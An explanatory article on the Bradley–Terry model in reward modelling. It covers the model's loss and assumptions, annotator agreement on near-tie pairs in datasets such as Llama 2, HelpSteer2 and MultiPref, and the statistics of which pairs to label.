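# Near-tie comparisons, preference margins and the Bradley–Terry assumption in reward modelling

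## What is the Bradley–Terry model, and what does it assume?

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a numerical score and converts the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a judge picks one over the other. Statisticians have used it since the 1950s to rank items from paired comparisons, and AI developers now use it to train reward models. A reward model is a network that gives a language model's response a single score. Developers train it on human choices so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones.

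The formula is simple and often works well. Doubts about it arise mainly when two responses are nearly equal, when annotators could report how much better one response is but have no way to do so, and when judgments do not fit on a single scale.

### How human choices become a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model until it can follow a user's instructions. They then collect human choices between responses and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

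OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking is split into preference pairs, which are two responses to one prompt with a label for the one the contractor preferred. Four ranked responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The label records only which response won, so a narrow win and a decisive one look the same in the data.

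The team built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, removing the final layer that predicts the next word and having the network output a single number. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted in one pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together in training fixed this. The team also split annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models matched the choices of the annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

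In the last step the policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets the reward model's score for it. Training on the score alone would be risky, because the reward model is only accurate for responses somewhat like those it was trained on, and a policy can drift towards responses whose high scores are mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

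r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). The size of the score gap between the two responses in a pair therefore matters as well as its sign. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by about 7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 55. If the true gap was 1 and the reward model returned 2, the responses are still in the right order, but the policy will favour the better one far more than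 the human choices warranted.

### The formula and its loss

In its oldest form the model gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability of choosing A over B is A's share of the total:

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Networks find it easier to output numbers that can be negative, so one writes p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

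P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the gap is zero. Solving for the gap gives log(P / (1 − P)) = r_A − r_B, so the score gap is the log-odds of choosing A. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A.

The loss follows by maximum likelihood, the practice of picking the scores under which the observed choices were most probable. For one preference pair, the probability of the choice that the annotator actually made is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns something to maximise into something to minimise. The loss for each pair is

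−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This is logistic regression with the score gap as the input. The table gives some values calculated from the formulas. The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly one training example pushes the two scores apart.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
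| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training pushes the two scores apart less strongly as the gap grows, but the push never reaches zero, so a single pair with a single label would drive its scores apart forever. In principle, disagreement between annotators stops this. If many annotators judge the same pair and a fraction q of them choose A, the average loss is lowest where σ(r_A − r_B) = q, so a 73% majority gives a gap of about 1.

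An ordinary reward model learns preference strength (how much better one response is) only from how consistently people choose one kind of response over another. The labels don't record that A is much better than B, but the model will score A much higher if people choose responses like A over responses like B almost every time. It has to learn this from similar responses because most pairs get only one label. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with public leaderboards that rank whole language models by the same formula. One such leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, over 26,000 per model on average, whereas a typical response in a reward-modelling dataset takes part in one comparison. Its score therefore depends on how the network generalises from other responses, and two responses that the network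 represents similarly will get similar scores whether or not people would treat them alike.

The loss does not fix the level of the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no gap and hence no prediction. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy either, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the reward as "scale-free" for this reason, which is a little misleading because doubling the scores does change the predictions, raising a probability of 0.73 to 0.88.

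Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same formula without training a separate reward network. Rafailov and colleagues took the solution for the best policy given above and rearranged it to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising constant that would take a great deal of computation to calculate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can put the remaining terms into the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) and train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reinforcement learning loop. The policy's own probabilities replace the reward model's scores. DPO therefore inherits every assumption listed below, even though it has no separate reward model.

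### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the underlying idea in 1927. He suggested that an object makes a slightly different impression on a person each time, that these impressions scatter around a fixed value in a bell curve, and that the person picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published essentially the Bradley–Terry formula, for ranking chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952 in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*. The title points to the statistics of experiments in which a judge can compare only a few of the items at a time, though papers on reward models often describe Bradley and Terry's version as a tool for ranking sports teams.

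R. Duncan Luce derived the formula differently in 1959. He assumed that the odds of picking A rather than B do not depend on what other options are available. It follows that the probability of choosing each option is proportional to its strength, for any number of options. With two options, this is Bradley and Terry's fraction.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the formula to training deep networks. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip. The paper compares the resulting scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who wins. Later work on language models, including InstructGPT, applied the method to written responses instead of clips. In 2026, Lambert still describes the Bradley–Terry reward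 model as the most common kind.

The result of a chess game is uncertain, but it is less obvious what is uncertain when someone compares two paragraphs. One explanation, from Sun and colleagues, is that we don't know which annotator will make the comparison. Each response has a true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each score, then always picks the response with the higher total. This gives the Bradley–Terry formula if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, or Thurstone's formula if it follows a normal distribution.

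The Bradley–Terry formula also results if the scores are fixed and the judging itself is random. So a probability of 0.73 that A is preferred could mean either that each annotator picks A 73% of the time, or that 73% of annotators always pick A and the others never do.

### Log-odds add along a chain

Suppose three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, are scored so that A is 1 point above B and B is 1 point above C. The formula gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 for A over B, and the same for B over C. A is then 2 points above C, so the probability of A over C must be σ(2) = 0.88. Equivalently, the odds multiply, so odds of about 2.7 to 1 in each of the first two comparisons give about 7.4 to 1 for A over C.

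In the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities that people prefer A to B and B to C determine the probability that they prefer A to C, so nobody has to compare A with C directly. Raheja and Pochhi name transitivity as one of the model's key assumptions, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. The formula is much stricter than that. If real annotators chose A over C 95% of the time, or 60% of the time, the three responses would stay in the right order, but no set of scores could reproduce all three probabilities.

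The Bradley–Terry model's strong assumption is that each response has a position on one line and that distances along the line add up. The choice of the logistic curve matters much less. If response A beats B with probability 0.73, and B beats C with probability 0.73, the logistic curve implies that A beats C with probability 0.88, while Thurstone's bell curve implies 0.89. Detecting that difference would take an enormous number of comparisons.

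Ordinary preference data are poorly suited to testing the Bradley–Terry assumption that log-odds add, meaning that the log-odds of preferring A to C equal those of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. If each response appears in only one pair, the dataset contains no such chains to check. Rankings do contain chains, but one person's ranking is consistent by construction, because putting A above B and B above C also puts A above C, whatever that person would have chosen had they seen only A and C. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the log-odds add.

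### The assumptions, one by one

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the Bradley–Terry model as a "local approximation to a complex feedback process". The approximation involves at least six assumptions. They are not fully independent (additivity follows from putting one score per response into the formula), but they can fail for different reasons, so it helps to consider them separately.

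1. Each response has one score, which holds for everybody. A population in which half the annotators want a terse answer and half want a thorough one would violate this, since the average score describes neither half. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) relaxes the assumption by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each user, although each user must then have a single consistent scale.

2. Only the gap matters. Two excellent responses 1 point apart should produce the same 73–27 split as two terrible responses 1 point apart. Annotators who read good answers closely but pick almost at random once both answers are bad would violate this.

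3. Log-odds add along a chain. A small but obvious improvement can violate this. Suppose B is terse, C is thorough, and people split evenly between them. Now let A be B with a typo corrected, so that 99% choose A over B. The formula then forces 99% for A over C as well, although a corrected typo would hardly settle the matter between terse and thorough. Cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, are the extreme case.

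4. The amount of randomness is the same for every prompt and every annotator. A mix of arithmetic questions, on which nearly everybody agrees, and poems, on which few do, would violate this, as would a mix of careful and careless annotators. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares the usual practice to "a unified rating system of chess, Go, and poker". He suggests dividing the score gap by a learned measure of how hard the two responses are to judge, which the standard loss in effect fixes at 1. Christiano and colleagues made a cruder correction: they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however wide the gap, whereas the plain formula treats a slip of the finger on an easy pair as nearly impossible.

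5. There are two possible answers and a tie is not one of them. An annotator who finds the responses equal and clicks the left one to get on with the job would violate this, because the data then contain a winner that nobody preferred. Christiano and colleagues did offer an "equally good" button, and recorded such answers as half a vote for each clip. That is a soft label of 0.5, a training target between the two definite outcomes, and it pulls the gap towards zero. When annotators could not compare two clips at all, the team threw the pair away. Indifference and incomparability are different states of mind, and a forced choice records both as a preference.

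6. Nothing outside the pair affects the choice. This is close to Luce's rule, and a change in which response people prefer when the order on the screen, the instructions or the other available options change would violate it. InstructGPT's own data collection gave it some room to fail: the contractors ranked each pair with two to seven other responses in the same set, and the loss then treated every pair as though the annotator had judged it alone.

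## How reliable are human choices between nearly equal responses?

People are much less consistent when choosing between two nearly equal responses than when one is clearly better. The reason is hard to establish from a dataset with one choice per pair, because the data look the same whether annotators were guessing, disagreeing with one another or unsure how to weigh the responses' different merits.

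### Accuracy by strength of preference in Llama 2

The best-known figures come from *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of language models that Meta released that year. Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model and chose one. They could not declare a tie, but they rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way and set aside 1,000 from each batch to test its two reward models, one trained for helpfulness and the other for safety.

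The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which a reward model scored the annotator's choice higher. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 64.6 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 57.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
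| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| All pairs | 63.2 | 56.2 | 64.5 |

Each model did well on its own kind of data when the annotator saw a large difference between the responses, but barely beat chance when the annotator saw almost none. The middle column shows how the safety model did at judging helpfulness, a task it is poorly suited to because it learned mostly from safety data. It trails the helpfulness model by 16 points on the clearest pairs but by only 2.5 points on the closest ones, so near ties do little to help show which of two reward models is better.

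Close pairs were also common. The safety model's overall accuracy of 64.5% is lower than its accuracy on "slightly better" pairs. If the overall figure counts every pair equally, at least 56% of the safety test pairs must have been "slightly" or "negligibly" better.

The share of "negligibly better" pairs grew with successive batches, while the share of "significantly better" pairs fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that the policy was improving, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. This shift can lower a reward model's overall accuracy even if the model gets no worse at judging pairs of any given closeness. The team argues that accuracy on clearly different pairs matters most for improving the policy, but those pairs become scarcer as the policy improves.

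### One label per pair cannot separate noise from model error

Touvron and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on close pairs to annotators' subjectivity and to the fine details that separate similar responses. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it. Suppose that in every pair a share q of annotators prefers the more popular response, and that the reward model picks the more popular response with probability a. The test set holds one annotator's choice per pair. The reward model matches that choice when both side with the majority or when both side against it:

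accuracy = a · q + (1 − a) · (1 − q)

Very different situations can then produce the 54.7% that Meta measured on its closest helpfulness pairs. The last column below gives the chance that two annotators agree, q² + (1 − q)².

| Annotators who prefer the more popular response | Reward model picks the more popular response | Accuracy against one label | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.7% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.4% |
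| 73.5% | 60% | 54.7% | 61.0% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 100% |

The reward model is perfect in the top row, where the annotators split almost evenly, and nearly useless in the bottom row, where they are unanimous. Collecting a second label for each pair would distinguish the two cases.

Meta's other evidence suggests that annotators account for at least some of the problem. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agreed more often on clearly different responses than on similar ones. In a separate evaluation, three people compared each Llama 2 response with a rival model's response on a seven-point scale that included "about the same". Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower when the two models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, than when one model was clearly stronger.

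Collecting more labels shows how evenly people split, but it doesn't show whether they were paying attention. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study the comparisons that ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to make between two responses. They model the probability that a user picks the first response as

½ + η · (p − ½)

where p is the share of the whole population that would prefer it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for full attention. A fully attentive user with p at 0.6 picks the first response 60% of the time. So does a user with η at 0.2 who is choosing between responses on which everybody would agree if they read them.

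Cai and Li avoid this problem by taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Users who favour the stronger model no more often than chance are probably not reading carefully. The method needs an outside estimate of how often the stronger model should win, which they suggest getting from a few dozen comparisons by engineers or language experts.

### Agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference

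Three to five annotators judged most pairs of responses in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. They rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, then compared the two directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators marked one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and the team coded their choices from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better). Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equal, because the team wanted to discourage noncommittal answers.

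Raw agreement was 0.489 on quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so −3 against 3 counts far more than −1 against 1. The team then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs whose three labels still spanned more than two points. Agreement rose to 0.843, then to 0.878 after the team also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as two votes of −1 and one of 1. These pairs made up 22% of samples.

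The two higher figures describe the cleaned data, so they are a poor guide to how well the annotators agreed. Discarding the labels that differ most from the rest would raise agreement even if the labels were random. It can also hide serious disagreement. If three of five annotators call Response 2 much better and the other two call Response 1 much better, the rule keeps only the three matching labels, and the dataset records a strong preference for Response 2.

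The order of responses on the screen may also affect close decisions. Annotators slightly preferred Response 2 in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%, so Response 2 received 56% of slight preferences, compared with 52% of stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may be more impressed by the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. An order effect seems to better explain why the skew is larger among slight preferences, since stronger models should also win more of the comparisons with a clear winner. But the helpfulness ratings favoured Response 2 by a similar amount overall (39.3% of pairs to 33.9%), which suggests that the second responses were better, unless order affected the ratings too. Showing the same pairs in both orders would help to settle this.

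The same dataset gives some reason to think that close choices carry real information. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed what the team calls a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so two responses that both deserve a 3 can still differ in ways people notice when comparing them directly.

However, "consistent" appears to mean only that the average of the three most similar labels did not round to zero, and guesswork can produce that. If annotators find two responses exactly equal and toss a coin between the two "slightly better" options, three annotators will all choose the same response 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three will always agree. Coin tosses could therefore produce a rate of 45.5%, depending on how many pairs had four or five annotators.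 Stronger evidence would be that two or three annotators' choices predict the choice of another annotator whose label was not used to pick the winner.

### Three reasons for an even split

An even split can arise in at least three ways. Annotators may be indifferent because the responses are about equally good. They may disagree, with half firmly preferring a short answer and half a thorough one. Or each annotator may see different strengths in the two responses, for example that one is more accurate and the other easier to follow, and have no settled way of weighing them.

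These possibilities should leave different traces if researchers collect more than one forced choice per pair:

| Cause of the split | Several people rate the strength of their preference | The same person judges the pair again | Someone slightly improves one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Ties and slight preferences in both directions | The choice often changes | Most people now choose the improved response |
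| Opposed views | Strong preferences in both directions | The choice stays the same | Few people switch |
| Mixed merits | Often slight or unsure | The choice may change with what the person notices | Many people remain undecided |

The improvement in the last column could be as small as a corrected typo, as in the earlier example of a terse and a thorough answer.

Given enough labels for an evenly split pair, a Bradley–Terry model would ideally return a score gap near zero whatever the reason for the split, but the reason matters in practice. If people are indifferent, it doesn't matter which response the policy learns to produce. If they hold opposed views, either response will leave about half of them with the one they clearly like less. If each person is torn between different merits, the best answer may be a third response that is both accurate and clear.

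### How often annotators firmly disagree

Dataset publishers have often released only one combined label per pair, which hides whether annotators were indifferent or disagreed with each other. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained and released the individual labels for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that individual labels like HelpSteer2's also let researchers study ties in which annotators have no preference.

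Four annotators judged each MultiPref pair, either calling it a tie or choosing a response and saying whether it was slightly or significantly better. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs diverged. In 11% of all pairs, annotators had significant preferences in both directions. Both figures exclude the most obvious near ties, where annotators disagreed but recorded only slight preferences or ties.

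For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred preferences by subtracting one helpfulness rating from the other, treating a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant. By this measure, 24% of pairs diverged and 15% had significant preferences on both sides. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The two datasets used different questions, scales and pairs, so the higher kappa may not mean that HelpSteer2's annotators were more reliable.

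Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and looked for causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one MultiPref pair, the responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting appeared in 20% and 32% of cases respectively, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss or take less seriously, appeared in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes.

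That conclusion is probably too strong for this evidence. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and most pairs of responses differ in length or formatting whether or not those differences explain a disagreement. The researchers' agreement on the causes was only moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Occasional mistakes can also look like opposed views when several people judge each pair. If four annotators all strongly favour the same response but each has a 5% chance of marking the wrong one, about 19% of such pairs will get a strong vote for each response. The 11% in MultiPref therefore can't all be attributed to differences in taste, though mistakes seem unlikely to explain most of it, since many pairs have no such unanimous preference.

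Ordinary reward models did not reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the majority choices, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the models gave an average probability of 0.79 that the higher-scoring response would be preferred. Where most annotators called a tie, the average was still 0.66. Score gaps on diverging pairs resembled those on pairs where people agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label.

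The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify divisive pairs, meaning those with strong preferences on both sides. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance, so a small score gap did not identify divisive pairs.

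A modified reward model did somewhat better. It predicts an average score and a variance for each response, and was trained on ties and preference strengths as well as winners. It reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy at predicting individual choices. These modest improvements show that text contains some clues about which responses will divide people.

### Asking the same person again

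Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice can show whether they disagree because they hold firm, opposing preferences or because each of them wavers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and one response in each pair drew on a stored memory of personal details. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers.

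When participants had first called one response "much better", they chose the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". Random answers would match less than 50% of the time, because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change. The difference between the two rates is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be luck. More strikingly, about a quarter of the "much better" choices had changed three days later. Strong ratings are evidently not always stable, which is another reason for caution about the 11% in MultiPref.

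The team responded by excluding the slight preferences from its later experiments, which left 291 of the 821 usable judgments. An AI model had already selected these pairs for substantial differences in content, so two responses can evidently differ a great deal and still be close in value to the reader.

Other recent figures on agreement are higher, but they do not isolate close pairs. Human annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, with ties allowed. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled a human-checked dataset without AI tools matched 76–81% of the original labels. With help from a language model and a set of similar examples, the match rose to 84–93%. Some disagreement may therefore come from a lack of expertise or effort, especially on mathematics and coding. However, people who rely on similar tools may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

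Repeat tests can also miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers, but to a different question from the one a colleague is answering. They recommend also varying the wording and the order of the options when repeating a comparison. If the choice changes with the order, the interface is producing the preference. If it changes with the wording, the annotator may be constructing a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

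Ghafouri and colleagues tested inconsistency on two datasets of individual ratings, not on close pairs. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency did not simply average out. They still accept that an unstable choice can be informative. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. An annotator with no preference may make a similar run of choices by chance, but those choices contain no preference for a reward model to learn.

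## Do near ties teach a reward model anything, or only add noise?

One person's choice between two nearly equal responses is weak evidence of which is better, but thousands of such choices can be good evidence of what people value, provided the responses differ in ways the reward model can recognise and the annotators' errors cancel out. Experiments on this seem to conflict, largely because researchers mean different things by a close or "hard" pair.

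### Finding the winner of one pair

If 55% of people would choose A over B, a single annotator will pick the less popular response 45% of the time. Asking more people helps, but slowly. Suppose they answer independently and a share p prefers the more popular response. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the number of votes must be roughly

n ≈ 2.7 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves 5% in the upper tail of a bell curve. When p is 0.55, the formula gives about 270 votes. The approximation is too crude when p is 0.9, but an exact calculation shows that three votes are enough, because a majority of them will be right 97% of the time. Halving the distance between p and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

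Most datasets contain one vote per pair. If the reward model currently scores two responses equally, that vote pushes their scores apart with a strength of ½, in whichever direction the annotator chose. If people split 55–45 on 100 similar pairs, most of the pushes cancel, leaving a net push of 5 towards the more popular kind of response. With a 90–10 split, the same number of labels leaves a net push of 40. The near ties therefore cost as much to label but give an eighth of the net push. A large network may learn even less from them, because it can memorise individual labels instead of averaging them.

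*From Approximation to Emergence* likewise warns that labels may become noisy and expensive when pairs are too similar. But it also says that the choice of pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, and the argument for including near ties starts from that point.

### Estimating the score gap

Fisher information measures how much an observation helps in estimating an unknown number. With many observations, the variance of the best estimate is approximately 1 divided by the total information, so four times the information halves the typical error.

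The Bradley–Terry model gives a short formula for the information in one vote. Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B, and let p be the true probability of picking A. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the score gap is y − p. Fisher information is the variance of this slope, which is the variance of a biased coin toss:

information per vote = p(1 − p)

The information is highest at an exact tie, at 0.25, and falls to 0.045 at a gap of 3. The table lists it alongside the number of votes needed to find the winner.

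| Share choosing the more popular response | Score gap | Votes for a 95% chance that the majority is right | Fisher information per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | about 270 | 0.248 |
| 60% | 0.4 | about 65 | 0.240 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 11 | 0.197 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 3 | 0.090 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 1 | 0.045 |

So votes give the most information about the size of the gap on near ties, even though those pairs need the most votes to identify the winner. With 270 votes, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.12 when the true gap is 0.2 and about 0.29 when it is 3. The estimate is more precise for the near tie, but an error of 0.12 can easily hide the sign of a gap of 0.2, whereas a gap of 3 is too large for an error of 0.29 to obscure which response won.

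By contrast, three votes on a 90–10 pair are enough to identify the winner but almost useless for estimating how much better it is. All three votes will agree 73% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite. Large gaps are also harder to tell apart, since a change from 3 to 4 only moves the share of votes from 95% to 98%, while a change from 0 to 1 moves it from 50% to 73%, which is far easier to notice.

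This calculation already includes the randomness that makes near ties look useless. Suppose the model's gap is wrong by a small amount δ. Each label pushes the gap back towards the right value by about p(1 − p)δ on average, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Both are largest at a tie, but the average push grows faster than the standard deviation as p approaches one half.

### Learning from many pairs at once

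A reward model learns from many pairs together rather than estimating each pair's gap separately. Imagine 270 different pairs in which the responses are equally good except that one cites a source, and suppose 55% of people prefer the response with the citation. One label per pair can't reliably show which response most people prefer in that pair. But the total count will favour citations about 95% of the time, and the reward model can apply this preference to responses it has never seen. For learning the preference, one label on each of 270 pairs is as good as 270 labels on one pair, and probably better, since the preference may not hold for every prompt.

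Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the corresponding formula for the last layer of a reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of features that the network has extracted from the text. The information that one vote provides about the weights is

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

where d is the list of differences between the two responses' features, and d dᵀ is the grid of all products of two entries in that list. A vote is therefore most useful when its outcome is uncertain and the two responses also differ substantially.

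Near-duplicates fail the second requirement. If two responses differ only by a comma, p is close to one half but d is close to zero, so the vote contains almost no information. With a single feature of weight 1, the feature difference equals the score gap and the information is p(1 − p)d². This is 0.01 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.20 at a gap of 1. It peaks at 0.44 when the gap is about 2.4, where 92% of people choose the better response. If responses differed in only one respect, the most informative pairs to label would be fairly easy ones.

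But responses can differ in many respects and still be nearly tied. If one is much more accurate and the other much clearer, the differences can offset each other, and both parts of the formula are then large. The vote helps show how people weigh accuracy against clarity, whereas a win for a response that is better in both respects would reveal little about that trade-off. Near ties are most valuable when the responses have different strengths, though individual annotators may also find these comparisons the hardest to judge.

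All of this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that errors average out. Random errors are fairly harmless. If 30% of annotators' answers are coin tosses, a 55–45 split becomes 53.5–46.5, and the number of votes needed to find the winner roughly doubles to 550, but the majority still favours the right response. Consistent errors are much worse. Suppose 55% of people would prefer the shorter response if they read both carefully, but one vote in ten goes automatically to the longer one. The shorter response's share falls to 49.5%, and more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain. The same bias would reduce a 90% majority for the shorter response to 81%, which wouldn't change the winner.

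### Experiments on choosing pairs

In comparative judgement, teachers rank students' essays by repeatedly choosing the better of two. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated this process to find out which pairs a teacher should judge next. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes recovered the true ranking best when noise was low to moderate. At the highest noise levels, rankings were better when the pairs chosen were those expected to spread the estimated scores further apart relative to their uncertainty.

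The team also replaced some of the simulated judgements with random choices. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of them had little effect on the ranking. This supports the idea that random errors average out, but the conditions were favourable. Each essay in such a ranking is compared several times (the team cites a finding that about ten comparisons per essay are generally enough), whereas a response in a reward-modelling dataset is often compared only once. The team also simulated only random errors, so it did not test the effect of consistent biases.

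Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs for a reward model. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and the responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs. They used each method to pick between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label, then retrained the reward model before the next round. They tested how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts, and how good its top choice was.

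D-optimal design, a classical statistical method, and a variant that takes earlier labels into account gave the best and most stable results. D-optimal design chooses a batch of pairs to maximize the determinant of the total information matrix, which in effect favors both uncertain outcomes and varied feature differences. It did better than picking the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 50% or those with the largest predicted score gaps.

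The two studies are consistent. In essay ranking, each essay has its own score and no features, so apart from the scores, every pair differs by the same amount, and only the uncertainty of the outcome matters. Reward models share features between responses, so choosing pairs only for their uncertain outcomes can waste labels on responses that barely differ. When Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more, every method improved, and the method that picked the most uncertain pairs improved the most.

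However, existing reward models, rather than human annotators, supplied the labels in these experiments. These models give each response a single score, so their preferences cannot form cycles or depend on the order in which the responses are shown. The results show that moderately close, varied pairs are worth labelling when the labels follow a single score. They are weaker evidence about human annotators, whose choices may not fit any single score when the responses are close.

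### What an ensemble found in Anthropic's data

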